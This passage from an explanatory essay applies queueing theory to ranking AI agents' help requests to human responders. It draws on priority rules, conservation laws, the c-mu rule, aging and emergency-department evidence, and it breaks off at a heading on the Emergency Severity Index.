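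A shared pool clears a burst of requests sooner than separate teams do, but it spreads the delay to every department. Suppose 60 extra requests about an expired password reach the finance team at once while ordinary requests keep coming. A single pool clears them in just under an hour, during which everyone's new requests wait up to nine minutes. With separate teams, the other four departments are unaffected, but the finance team needs about five hours to clear the burst, and its new requests wait up to 50 minutes. An emergency line, such as Waymo's hotline for first responders, may be worth keeping separate even if bursts elsewhere then take longer to clear.

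For most other work, an overflow rule keeps much of the benefit of both a shared pool and separate teams. Each request goes first to the group or person that knows the task, and anyone who is free can take it once it has waited longer than someone new to the task would need to read up on it. A password request could move at once, and a design question after several minutes. The hospital's physicians did something similar without a formal rule. When one of them got three critical patients in a row, two colleagues each took one.

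## Rules for deciding who is answered first

Responders regularly finish one request and find several others waiting. The simplest rule is to take the oldest request first, which Gans and colleagues mention as an option for call centers where every employee can handle every type of call. Under this rule, nobody has to judge what a request is worth, and no new request is taken before one that is already waiting.

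First come, first served can also give the lowest mean time from arrival to answer. *A conservation law for single-server queues and its applications* (2016) proves this for one responder who is never idle while requests wait, in comparison with other rules that ignore how much work each request still needs. The proof assumes that a request in progress needs, on average, no more time than a new one. The earlier mix of two-minute approvals and 32-minute investigations doesn't meet that condition, because a request still unfinished after two minutes needs another 30.

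The rule's weakness is that it ignores urgency. With 26 responders, every request waits 3.9 minutes on average, however pressing it is.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, each request is assigned to a priority class, and a free responder takes the oldest request from the highest class that has any waiting. In the basic version, responders finish each request before starting another. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Cobham, 1954) derives the mean wait for each class.

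The formula follows from adding up what a request has to wait for. An urgent request finds all N responders busy with probability C, the Erlang C chance of waiting. The next responder then becomes free after S/N on average, since N people who each take S finish one request every S/N. The request also waits for any urgent requests ahead of it. By Little's law there are λ₁W₁ of these, and the pool needs S/N for each. This gives

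W₁ = C × S/N + σ₁W₁

where σ₁ = λ₁S/N is the share of the pool's capacity that urgent requests take up. A routine request waits for all of this, for the routine requests ahead of it, and for every urgent request that arrives in the meantime. Solving the equations for any number of classes gives

W_p = (C × S/N) / ((1 − σ_(p−1)) × (1 − σ_p))

Here σ_p is the share of capacity that classes 1 to p use together, and σ₀ is zero. The formula assumes independent arrivals and the same exponential distribution of handling times in every class.

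Suppose that 30 of the 300 requests an hour are urgent. With 26 responders, C is 78% and S/N is 11.5 seconds, so their product, the top line of the formula, is 9 seconds. Urgent requests take up 0.096 of capacity (2.5/26), and all requests together take up 0.962. The urgent wait is 9/(1 − 0.096), or 10 seconds. The routine wait is 9/((1 − 0.096) × (1 − 0.962)), or 4.3 minutes. Ranking cuts the urgent wait from 3.9 minutes to 10 seconds and adds only 25 seconds to the routine wait.

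### Interrupting work in progress

A stricter version of the rule lets an urgent request interrupt a routine one, which the responder resumes afterward. In the pool of 26, urgent requests would then almost never wait, but they waited only 10 seconds without interruptions, because with so many people working, someone finishes a request every 11.5 seconds.

The interruptions could easily take more time than they save. About 23 urgent requests an hour would arrive when everyone was busy and interrupt a responder. If the responder lost one minute each time to rereading the routine request, that would use up almost 0.4 of the pool's one spare responder, and the mean wait over all requests would roughly double. One minute may be an underestimate, because employees in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found it laborious to return to a task.

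Interruption makes more sense for a person working alone. Suppose one responder gets ten requests an hour, one of them urgent, with the usual mean handling time of five minutes. Under strict priority, an urgent request waits 4.5 minutes on average if it cannot interrupt and 27 seconds if it can. *Mean Waiting Times in Discrete-Time Priority Queues with Geometrically Distributed Idle Periods* (2026) points out that the lowest-priority requests wait equally long to start either way, because the responder turns to them only when nothing more pressing is waiting. In this example, a routine request waits 27 minutes on average to start, and interruptions after that add an average of only 27 seconds.

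### Ranking moves waiting from one request to another

Ranking doesn't change the total waiting time for the pool of 26. Under first come, first served, 300 requests an hour wait an average of 3.9 minutes each. With ranking, the 10% that are urgent wait 0.17 minutes and the 90% that are routine wait 4.33 minutes, so the average is still 0.1 × 0.17 + 0.9 × 4.33 = 3.9 minutes. For each urgent request answered 225 seconds sooner, nine routine requests each wait 25 seconds longer.

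Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that this is no coincidence. For one responder, the sum

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₃W₃ + …

is the same under every rule in a broad class, where ρ_p is the arrival rate of class p times its mean handling time. If all classes have the same mean handling time, the sum is proportional to the average wait, so no ranking can reduce that average.

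Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, gives a short proof that, for one responder, the sum of each request's waiting time multiplied by its handling time is the same in any order. If request A is answered just before request B, swapping them makes A wait longer by B's handling time and B wait less by A's. When each change is multiplied by the handling time of the request it affects, the two products cancel, so the sum stays the same. A series of such swaps can turn any order into any other.

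The law assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, the responder is never idle while a request waits, the order of answering does not affect arrivals or handling times, and nobody interrupts work in progress. Because the law uses class averages, the rule must also not favor quick requests within a class. With agents, the order can affect both arrivals and handling times. A blocked agent asks nothing new until it gets its answer, and a late answer may take longer to write because the responder has to catch up with the task.

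For several responders, an early version of the law covers only classes whose handling times follow the same distribution, as in the running example. *Multi-Channel Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) derives a more general version for classes that differ. Dijkstra shows that the original sum, which adds up each job's wait multiplied by its handling time, can change when handling times differ. The example has two servers and three jobs that arrive together and take one, one and two minutes. If the two-minute job starts immediately, a one-minute job waits a minute and the sum is 1. If both one-minute jobs start first, the two-minute job waits a minute and the sum is 2.

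When handling times differ, ranking can reduce the average wait considerably, even for one responder. In the earlier example of a person who receives ten requests an hour, nine might be two-minute approvals and one a 32-minute investigation. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) shows that, for one responder, the numerator of Cobham's formula is half the arrival rate times the mean squared handling time. The average wait is then 53 minutes under first come, first served. If approvals go first, they wait an average of 13 minutes and investigations 76, which reduces the overall average to 19. Kleinrock's sum stays the same because it counts an investigation 16 times as much as an approval, so the responder has the same amount of work waiting but in fewer requests.

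### How many requests belong in the top class

A priority class helps its members less as it grows, and what is left of the routine class pays more. For the pool of 26, Cobham's formula gives:

| Share ranked urgent | Mean urgent wait | Mean routine wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| 30% | 13 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| 50% | 17 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| 80% | 39 seconds | 17 minutes |
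| 90% | 67 seconds | 29 minutes |

Cobham advised keeping the top priority class as small as possible and its handling times short. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* (1975) seems to recommend the opposite. It finds that with two classes, everyone whose waiting cost is at least average can go in the top class, and that at high load almost everyone should.

The two recommendations suit different mixes of requests. If a few requests are far more urgent than the rest, a small top class protects them. If the harm from delay is instead spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best split in the pool of 26 puts about 84% of requests in the upper class. The 16% that delay harms least then do most of the waiting, and the total harm from delay falls by two-thirds compared with first come, first served. A top class of 10% would reduce it by only about 10%.

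An organization can have both advantages by using three classes. With 10% of requests in the top class, 70% in the middle and 20% at the bottom, the mean waits are 10 seconds, 43 seconds and 17 minutes respectively. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) shows that as a server approaches full utilization, only the lowest class's wait grows without limit.

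### Delay cost per minute of handling

Strict priority needs somebody to decide which class goes first. If each request has a known delay cost per minute, comparing two requests is enough to derive a rule. Suppose request A costs c_A for every minute it waits and takes S_A minutes to handle, and request B costs c_B and takes S_B. If A goes first, B waits S_A minutes, which costs c_B × S_A. If B goes first, the cost is c_A × S_B. A should therefore go first if

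c_A/S_A > c_B/S_B

Suppose request A costs \$2 for each minute it waits and takes two minutes to answer, while request B costs \$10 for each minute it waits and takes 20 minutes to answer. Answering A first makes B wait two minutes, which costs \$20. Answering B first makes A wait 20 minutes, which costs \$40. A therefore goes first, even though each minute of delay to B is five times as expensive.

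Queueing theorists write μ for the handling rate 1/S, so serving the request with the largest c × μ first is called the c-mu rule. The 2003 call-center lecture *Skills-Based Routing and its Operational Complexities* breaks the rule into three cases. If handling times are equal, the request with the highest delay cost goes first. If delay costs are equal, the request that is quickest to handle goes first. If both differ, the request with the largest ratio of delay cost to handling time goes first.

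For a fixed batch of requests and one responder, sorting by this ratio gives the lowest possible total cost. This is Smith's rule. It follows from the comparison of two requests, because any other sequence has at least one neighboring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the cost without affecting any other request.

Suppose a person returns from lunch to four requests, each of which costs money for every minute it waits. The first to arrive, a design review, takes 30 minutes to answer and costs \$3 a minute. A missing password takes two minutes and costs \$1 a minute, a billing fault takes ten minutes and costs \$20 a minute, and a time-zone question takes five minutes and costs 20 cents a minute. The prices are invented, but they show how much the order can matter.

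| Rule | Order | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Design, password, billing, time zone | \$678 |
| Quickest first | Password, time zone, billing, design | \$191 |
| Costliest first | Billing, design, password, time zone | \$78 |
| Smith's rule | Billing, password, design, time zone | \$54 |

Requests normally keep arriving while the responder works. Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits D. R. Cox and Smith with showing that ranking classes by the same ratio is still best when one server handles them all and each extra minute of delay does as much harm as the one before. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) applies this rule to requests waiting for a language model and proves it optimal in a fluid model.

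The c × μ rule needs a correction when requests can lapse. *Stochastic dynamic job scheduling with interruptible setup and processing times* (2025) describes a variant that divides c × μ by the rate at which waiting requests leave. A request that will probably disappear soon ranks lower, since its delay cost would stop anyway. That is sensible if the agent is about to find the answer itself. If the agent is about to act on a bad guess, c has to include the expected damage, or the rule will give too low a rank to the requests that most need an answer.

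### Deadlines

Earliest deadline first answers requests in order of deadline, so it requires only a deadline for each request. When one responder handles a fixed batch, it meets every deadline if any order can. If an order meets every deadline but puts a request directly ahead of one with an earlier deadline, swapping the two keeps both on time. The request with the earlier deadline finishes sooner, and the other finishes when the pair used to finish, which was by the earlier deadline and therefore before its own. Repeating such swaps puts the whole batch in order of deadline.

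Earliest deadline first can fail badly once some deadline cannot be met. Suppose one responder has three requests that each take five minutes and need answers within 4, 8 and 12 minutes. Under this rule, the responder finishes them after 5, 10 and 15 minutes, all late. If the responder sets aside the first, which could not be answered in time anyway, the other two are done after 5 and 10 minutes, both on time. In an overloaded queue, this failure can keep happening for hours, with responders always working on the request that has just become too late to answer on time.

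Deadlines can also give urgent requests mild priority. If every urgent request gets a deadline one minute after it arrives and every routine one gets ten minutes, the rule amounts to first come, first served with a nine-minute head start for urgent requests. The 2003 lecture describes a call center that gives its most valued customers a 15-second head start. In an example with 35 staff and 1,000 calls an hour, those customers waited about 17 seconds on average and everyone else about 25. A valued customer can overtake only routine callers who arrived up to 15 seconds earlier, whereas under strict priority they would go ahead of every routine caller still waiting.

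### When each further minute costs more

The c-mu rule assumes that the tenth minute of delay is as harmful as the first. Van Mieghem argues that this is usually wrong, citing perishable goods, aircraft low on fuel and customers with a promised delivery date. Factories also often rush orders that have waited too long, which would make no sense if every minute of delay did equal harm. An agent with twenty minutes of other work is like the customer with a delivery date, because waiting does no harm for the first twenty minutes and every minute after that is idle time.

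His generalized c-mu rule replaces the constant c with the marginal cost c(t), the cost of one more minute's wait for a request that has already waited t minutes. A free responder compares the oldest request in each class and takes the one with the highest c(t) × μ. Suppose waiting costs a constant 10 cents a minute in one class, while in another the cost per minute starts at zero and rises by one cent every minute. If requests in both classes take equally long to handle, one from the second class goes first once it has waited more than ten minutes. Within a class, the oldest request goes first, which is best if marginal cost never falls and nobody can tell in advance which requests will be quick.

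Van Mieghem proved that the rule nearly minimizes delay costs when a pool runs near full capacity. *Scheduling Flexible Servers with Convex Delay Costs* (Mandelbaum and Stolyar, 2004) extended the result to servers with different skills. Each server uses its own handling rate for each type of request, so two people who become free at the same moment may correctly choose different requests. The rule needs no forecast of arrivals, which helps an organization with few records.

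At ordinary loads it can act too late. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, consider jobs that cost nothing until a deadline and a great deal afterward. Their current cost is zero right up to the deadline, so the generalized rule favors them only after they have missed it. The remedy is to use the expected cost a little later:

index = μ × the average of c(t + X)

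X is a random look-ahead time, exponentially distributed with mean 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the arrival rate of that class. The average look-ahead time is longer when these requests arrive more often.

In one example, a single responder answers five-minute questions. Three questions an hour come from agents that have twenty minutes of other work and then lose \$1 for every idle minute. The other questions cost a constant 25 cents a minute. The mean look-ahead is 6.7 minutes, and a question from the first group moves ahead of the others about nine minutes before its agent runs out of work. If the first group sent six questions an hour, each would move ahead about 14 minutes before its agent ran out of work.

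Gurushankar, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *LookAhead* that this index is the best rule among those that score each request only by its class and age and never lower the score as it waits. The proof covers one server and two classes, one with a constant delay cost and one whose cost can rise with waiting. Even in this small case, it is unknown how much better a rule could do by using information about the whole queue, and no task-by-task score is optimal in every situation. For more classes and servers, the evidence comes from simulations. Aalto (2025), in *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited*, found that a related index did systematically better than the generalized c-mu rule. The gains were apparently largest for a single server with very uneven handling times, which sounds much like one person looking after several agents.

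### A short trivial request against a long grave one

Suppose a password request takes one minute to answer and costs \$1 for each minute it waits, while a billing fault takes 40 minutes and costs \$30 a minute. The c-mu rule ranks requests by cost per minute of waiting divided by minutes to answer, so the password request, at 1, goes ahead of the billing fault, at 0.75. This order costs \$30 in waiting, and the reverse would cost \$40. If there were thirty password requests, the rule would put all of them ahead of the billing fault. Delaying the billing fault would then cost \$900, while answering it first would cost \$1,200 in delays to the password requests.

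The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the fault costing \$30 a minute. If the fault costs \$300 a minute, answering the passwords first costs \$9,000 instead of \$1,200. A modest error in c matters little, because it only reorders requests that rank nearly equal. A tenfold error is expensive, and it is most likely with an unfamiliar fault whose effects nobody has worked out yet.

It is often better to split the serious request. Switching off the payment system may take two minutes and stop nearly all the harm, so that step has a ratio of 15 and goes far ahead of any password request. Working out who is owed a refund takes the other 38 minutes and can wait with much less harm.

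The main danger is ranking requests by handling time alone. *Dynamic Scheduling of a Parallel-Server Queueing System* (2026) simulated a queue in which the classes that took longest to handle were also made increasingly costly to delay. Under a quickest-first rule, the customers who were most costly to delay piled up, and c-mu did much better as the differences in cost widened. Responders who clear the easy questions first to shorten the list are following the quickest-first rule, perhaps without meaning to.

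### High stakes with low urgency

The question about deleting the only copy of seven years of customer records is due in three weeks, so its delay cost today is almost zero. Every cost-based rule puts it near the bottom, which is right for now. In the pool of 26, even the lowest-ranked fifth of requests wait only 17 minutes on average, so someone will probably answer it the same day. In an overloaded pool, it could still be unanswered when the three weeks are up.

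Looking ahead helps little, because the lead time grows only with the logarithm of the cost of lateness. In the example with one responder, raising that cost from \$1 to \$1,000 a minute means the question moves forward about 55 minutes before the deadline instead of nine, which still leaves little time to find the person who knows what the archive contains. A simple fix is to give the question an earlier deadline that leaves room for careful work, and to reserve time for that work.

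Stakes should also affect how long the responder spends on a request. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (2026) treats handling time as a choice and concludes that the most delay-sensitive requests should go first and get the shortest handling. But it assumes that every request benefits equally from a longer look, whereas the archive needs a longer look than the airline seat, whichever is answered first.

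### A deadline that has already passed

How the queue should treat a late request depends on whether further delay would do more harm. When an agent has run out of other work, every additional minute is wasted, so the queue should still rank its question by the full loss from further delay. When the hold on an airline seat has expired, a quick answer can't recover the \$20. The queue should close that request or replace it with a new question about whether to book at the higher fare.

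The generalized c-mu and look-ahead results don't cover the airline seat, because they assume that the cost per minute never falls as a request waits. A system that uses either rule therefore needs a separate check for requests that have lost their value. The check should also run before the deadline, though its result will rarely be certain. If handling times are exponential with a mean of five minutes, a request started with four minutes left has a 55% chance of being answered in time. With one minute left, the chance is 18%, and the responder's time is probably better spent on another request.

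## How urgent requests end up waiting behind routine ones

With strict priority, the pool of 26 responders starts on urgent requests after 10 seconds on average. An urgent request can wait far longer if nobody ranks the queue, if the responders are in the middle of long jobs, or if it depends on a routine request that is still waiting. It can also be delayed if somebody wrongly labels it routine on arrival, if it becomes urgent after being labeled routine, or if other requesters exaggerate how urgent their requests are.

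### Nobody ranks the queue

Without ranking, an urgent request in the pool of 26 waits 3.9 minutes like any other, and much longer after a burst. Precautionary questions alone can cause a burst, as the robotaxis' confirmation checks did during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but doesn't say whether assistants could tell a car blocking an ambulance from one at an empty corner. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed.

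Collecting agents' questions into batches can delay urgent ones, however well they are ranked afterwards. If an inbox releases questions once an hour, each waits half an hour on average before anyone can rank it. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for agents that run in the background while their user does other work. Jin and colleagues warn that grouping requests reduces interruptions but may delay urgent decisions. They would keep less urgent questions quietly accessible and give time-sensitive ones a stronger signal.

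### Responders are in the middle of long jobs

If responders finish each job before starting another, even the top-ranked request has to wait when all of them are busy. The wait can be long when handling times are uneven. With one responder and the earlier mix of two-minute approvals and 32-minute investigations, investigations make up only a tenth of the requests but fill 64% of the working time, so an urgent request that finds the responder busy will usually have arrived during one. The average time left on the current job is then the mean squared handling time divided by twice the mean, or 106/10 = 10.6 minutes, which is more than double the average handling time of five minutes.

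Urgent requests wait less if responders divide long jobs into stages and check the queue between them. If each investigation has four eight-minute stages, the average time until the next check falls to about three minutes. Pausing between stages should also require less rereading than being interrupted mid-thought.

### An urgent request depends on a routine one

In computer science, priority inversion occurs when an important task has to wait for a less important one, which is itself stuck behind others. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) describes a famous case on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose software team Reeves led. Pathfinder had a single processor, and higher-priority tasks could interrupt lower-priority ones.

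The trouble started when a low-priority weather-data task locked a shared list, which kept other tasks from using it. Medium-priority tasks then interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock. A high-priority task that distributed instrument data needed the same lock, so it had to wait for the weather task, which could not run until the medium-priority tasks were done. The software checked eight times a second whether the distribution task had finished. When it had not, the spacecraft reset its computer and postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

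The remedy was priority inheritance, which Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990) had analyzed. While a task holds a resource that a more important task needs, it runs at the more important task's priority. The weather task would then have run before the medium-priority tasks, released the lock and returned to its usual priority. Pathfinder's operating system offered this option, but the system's maker had left it off by default for this kind of lock to save processing time.

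The fault appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were unusually busy, a combination the team had not tested. Engineers had seen the fault before landing but failed to reproduce it, and they turned to the landing software, which mattered more. As Reeves recounts in *Priority Inversion* (1999), they later reproduced and diagnosed it in under 18 hours, using a logging tool they had deliberately left in the flight software.

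Help requests can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent locks a customer table and keeps it locked while waiting for an answer to a routine question about date formats. A second agent has found that the payment system is charging customers twice. A responder has told the second agent to stop the charges, but it needs the locked table to do so. The date question therefore delays the repair, and under strict priority that question waits 4.3 minutes on average instead of 10 seconds. This delay would not appear in statistics on urgent requests, because the second agent got its answer promptly.

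With priority inheritance, the date question would rank as urgent until somebody answered it. The software has to record which agents are holding up which others, or nobody will know that the question matters. The robotaxis that blocked one another in San Francisco show the same problem physically, since the car in front may have the less important question.

### A request becomes urgent while it waits

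Hospitals can move a patient to a higher priority class if their condition gets worse. But *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* notes that they often have no automatic way to do this, so patients may have to approach the staff themselves.

An agent can report a change more easily than a sick person can. If it sends a question while it still has twenty minutes of other work, it can update the request when that work runs out. But it won't know about changes outside its own task. The time-zone question about the sales report becomes urgent if the finance director moves a meeting to an earlier time, this afternoon, and the agent may never hear about it. People affected by a delay therefore also need a way to raise a request's rank.

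### How routine requests starve

Ranking can also fail in the opposite direction. Under strict priority, routine requests get only the responders' time that urgent requests leave over. In the running example, urgent requests need 2.5 responders on average, which leaves 23.5 for a routine load of 22.5. If a fault causes a surge of urgent requests while 270 routine ones still arrive every hour, the remaining capacity shrinks quickly:

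| Urgent requests per hour | Responders left for routine requests | Routine requests answered per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.5 | 270 |
| 150 | 13.5 | 162 |
| 300 | 1 | 12 |
| 312 | 0 | 0 |

At 300 urgent requests an hour, a routine request with 100 others ahead of it waits more than eight hours. At 312, urgent requests alone take up all the responders' time, and routine ones wait until the surge ends. The early stages are easy to miss because at 150 urgent requests an hour, urgent requests still wait only 22 seconds on average while the routine backlog grows by 108 an hour.

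Routine waits can become very long even when the pool has enough people to handle every request. In Cobham's formula, the routine wait is the first come, first served wait divided by 1 − σ₁, where σ₁ is the share of capacity that urgent requests use. If the total load stays at 25 but 24 of it is urgent, the twelve routine requests that arrive each hour wait 51 minutes on average, even though the pool still has one spare responder.

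### Evidence that waiting does harm

Starvation matters because waiting can harm low-ranked cases. Much of the evidence for this comes from emergency departments, where people wait for hours rather than minutes. *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), covers 6.7 million people who visited major departments in 2021 and 2022. It excludes the most urgent 1.5% of patients. After adjusting for age, health and other differences, ONS found that the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.6 times as high for people who had spent six hours in the department as for those who had spent two, and 2.1 times as high for those who had spent twelve. Results were similar when ONS analyzed the four remaining triage levels separately, so the pattern also held for less urgent patients.

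ONS stresses that this is an association. Some people stay longer because they need specialist treatment, and there were no data on crowding.

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine estimates that 15,860 deaths in England in 2025 were associated with long waits. The estimate draws on a study of 5.2 million patients admitted through English emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018. The researchers predicted deaths within 30 days from age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation, time of arrival and crowding, then compared the prediction with the actual number. Relative to the prediction, deaths rose steadily as the time from arrival to ward transfer increased from five hours to twelve, beyond which the time records were unreliable. There was one extra death for every 82 patients whose transfer took six to eight hours. The records did not show how acutely ill patients were on arrival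 or separate treatment time from waiting time, so the excess may partly reflect patients who needed more care.

A narrower measure avoids some of that problem. *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding* (Howlett, Cameron and Wood, 2026) studied the time patients spend waiting for a bed after their assessment, when they receive little useful treatment. Among 49,034 medical admissions at three English departments, each additional four hours of waiting was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days and 8.6 more hours in the hospital. Those longer stays keep beds occupied, which delays the next patients. Late answers to agents could feed a backlog in the same way. If catching up with old questions added just 12 seconds to the average handling time, there would be enough work to keep all 26 responders in the pool constantly busy, and the backlog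 would never stabilize.

England's target of treating emergency patients within four hours provides stronger causal evidence. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimated the target's effect from how departure times bunched around the four-hour limit. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, and mortality fell by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which could also have saved lives. In a VoxEU article, the same researchers report that deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and that they found no such link with extra admissions. They call this evidence strongly suggestive but not causal.

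We can't estimate from these studies how much harm is caused by each minute of delay in answering an agent's question, but they are a reason not to treat a low triage rank as proof that a case can wait all day.

### Letting requests earn priority as they wait

Aging rules raise a request's rank as it waits. In an accumulating priority queue, which Kleinrock proposed in 1964, every request starts with no credit and gains it at a rate set by its class. A free responder takes the request with the most credit.

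Suppose urgent requests gain four points a minute and routine ones gain one. A routine request arrives at 10:00 and an urgent one at 10:06. If a responder becomes free at 10:07, the routine request has seven points and goes ahead of the urgent one, which has four. At 10:08 they are tied at eight points each, and after that the urgent request goes first.

The mean waits follow from counting who overtakes whom. Let b be the routine credit rate as a fraction of the urgent rate, here one quarter. A routine request has to wait for everything that was in the queue when it arrived, which takes W_F on average, the mean wait under first come, first served. Urgent requests that arrive later overtake it only if they come in during the first 1 − b of its wait, or the first three-quarters in this example. If urgent requests use a share u of the pool's capacity, those extra arrivals add u(1 − b)W_routine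 to the wait. So

W_routine = W_F + u(1 − b)W_routine = W_F / (1 − u(1 − b))

An urgent request would also wait W_F if it overtook nobody. Every time it overtakes a routine request, it saves the time the pool needs to finish one request. With r as the share of capacity that routine requests use, the total saving gives

W_urgent = W_F − r(1 − b)W_routine

The queue follows strict priority when b is zero and first come, first served when b is one. Bilodeau and Stanford (2020) derive the waits for a single server in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*. The counting argument also works for a pool of responders if handling times for all requests follow the same exponential distribution. *Lowest priority waiting time distribution in an accumulating priority Lévy queue* (2016) reports that earlier work extended the analysis to this case.

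In the pool of 26, W_F is 235 seconds, u is 0.096 and r is 0.865. With b = 0.25, the routine wait is 235/(1 − 0.096 × 0.75) = 253 seconds, and the urgent wait is 235 − 0.865 × 0.75 × 253 = 71 seconds. Other credit rates give:

| Routine credit rate (urgent = 1) | Mean urgent wait | Mean routine wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict priority) | 10 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| 0.1 | 35 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
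| 0.25 | 71 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| 0.5 | 2.1 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 1 (first come, first served) | 3.9 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

If aging raises the priority of waiting routine requests a quarter as fast as that of urgent ones, each urgent request waits a minute longer, while each routine request waits only about seven seconds less. The reduction is small because there are nine routine requests for every urgent one.

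### When aging is worth its price

If each minute a request waits does as much harm as the one before, the c-mu rule gives the best order, and aging only makes that order worse. Aging is easier to justify when long waits do disproportionate harm. If the harm from one more minute rises in proportion to the time already waited, Van Mieghem's generalized c-mu rule amounts to an accumulating priority queue, with credit rates set by how fast that harm rises for each class.

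Unreliable labels are a weaker reason for aging than they seem. Some requests labeled routine will be urgent, and aging helps them. But in the running example, it shortens each one's wait by seven seconds and lengthens the wait of each correctly labeled urgent request by 61. The two effects would balance only if all 270 requests labeled routine each hour were urgent. Aging limits how long a mislabeled request can wait at the bottom of the queue, which matters if the harm grows steeply with time, but correcting the label does far more good.

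Aging is more useful when a large share of requests rank as urgent. If 80% do, urgent requests wait 39 seconds under strict priority and the rest wait 17 minutes. With b = 0.25, the waits are 2.6 and 9.2 minutes. An organization might well prefer that if delaying urgent requests by two more minutes does little harm.

Aging delays urgent requests much more when the pool is overloaded. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* shows that as the load approaches capacity, the waits of all classes grow together, in inverse proportion to their credit rates. If routine requests earn credit at a quarter of the urgent rate (b = 0.25) and a backlog makes them wait 40 minutes, urgent requests wait about ten. Strict priority would hold the urgent wait to about 13 seconds, however long the routine queue became. The paper proposes a compromise in which the lowest class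 always goes last and the classes above it earn credit against each other. In one of its simulations, a surge of low-priority arrivals made every queue long under aging, but after a switch to strict priority only the lowest class still had a long queue. Someone has to accept that the lowest class may starve.

Another possible compromise is to give routine requests no credit until they have waited for a set time. Bilodeau and Stanford tested this with targets from Canadian emergency departments. They looked for the shortest mean wait for more urgent patients that still let 85% of less urgent patients start treatment within an hour. With a longer initial delay, the less urgent patients had to earn credit much faster afterward to meet the target, so the more urgent patients waited longer overall. In every case they tried, the more urgent patients' mean wait was shortest with no delay. When they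 instead fixed the target for the more urgent patients and minimized the less urgent patients' wait, the delay made practically no difference.

Their results also suggest that the credit rate often isn't worth tuning. Strict priority already meets the target for less urgent patients at low loads, and even first come, first served misses it at high loads. Aging affects whether the target is met only in a fairly narrow range of loads in between, and most real emergency departments are very busy.

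### Reserving responders

Another way to protect urgent requests is to reserve some responders for them, but this can make them wait longer when capacity is tight. If three of the 26 responders take only urgent requests and the other 23 take only routine ones, the mean waits are seven minutes for urgent requests and almost nine for routine ones. Both classes would wait less on average in one unranked queue, for the same reason that small separate teams are slower than a pool.

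A gentler version lets every responder take urgent requests but allows a routine one to start only if another responder stays free. With 26 responders, this cuts the urgent wait from 10 seconds to about one second but raises the routine wait from 4.3 minutes to almost an hour. With 30, it adds only about ten seconds to the routine wait, but the urgent wait is already very short without it.

Reserving someone for urgent requests makes more sense in a small pool with long jobs. If three people each handle half-hour requests, an urgent request that finds them all busy waits ten minutes on average for the first to finish. Keeping one person on work that is easy to drop would avoid most of those waits, but would reduce the pool's capacity for routine requests by up to a third. A separate telephone number is not enough. Waymo's hotline slowed down when responses to its cars did, presumably because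 both relied on some of the same people or systems.

### Ranking again when something changes

Aging uses only a request's class and waiting time, but other rules can also use new information about the request or the rest of the queue. For *Machine Learning-Based Patient Selection in an Emergency Department* (2022), Furian, Walker and colleagues simulated a typical department and computed good schedules with full knowledge of who would arrive and what they would need. They then trained a model to imitate those schedules using only what staff could know at the time, such as queue lengths, the time of day and how many patients were close to their target. The model did better than aging in most of the settings they tested. They also cite an earlier simulation in which aging balanced patients' stays better than separate fast-track units did.

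Both results come from simulations, and a learned rule depends on a realistic model of the pool. Responders to agents can get much of the benefit more simply by re-ranking the queue whenever an agent runs out of other work, a deadline moves or another agent gets blocked. Unlike aging, this moves up only the requests that have become more urgent.

### A safe default when nobody answers

No ranking rule guarantees an answer in time, so an agent also needs something safe to do if none comes. Pathfinder's reset worked this way. The mission lost the rest of a day's activities but kept the data already collected, and the team had designed the spacecraft to survive repeated resets. For the agent with a pending request to delete the only copy of seven years of records, the safe default is to keep the archive.

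A default that is safe for one agent may not be safe for hundreds. Koopman told Fortune that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. One car stopped on a quiet street does little harm, but many stopped at intersections during a blackout can block a city's traffic. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

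Some requests have no harmless default action for the agent to take while it waits. An agent that suspects a payment system of charging customers twice can do damage by leaving it on, or by switching it off if the suspicion is wrong. Reserving a responder is most justified for these requests. When there is a harmless default, the request should usually stay open after the agent has used it, because keeping an archive for another month, for example, doesn't settle whether anyone needs it.

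## How emergency departments and dispatchers rank need

Priority rules work only as well as the labels they sort by. In the pool of 26, ranking cuts the urgent wait from 3.9 minutes to 10 seconds if all 30 urgent requests an hour are labeled urgent. Somebody has to assign those labels, usually before anyone has fully investigated the problem. Triage nurses and ambulance call handlers routinely make such decisions with little information. Hospitals also record what happened to each patient afterward, so researchers can count how often cases were ranked as less pressing than they were (undertriage) or more pressing than they were (overtriage).

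### The Emergency Severity Index

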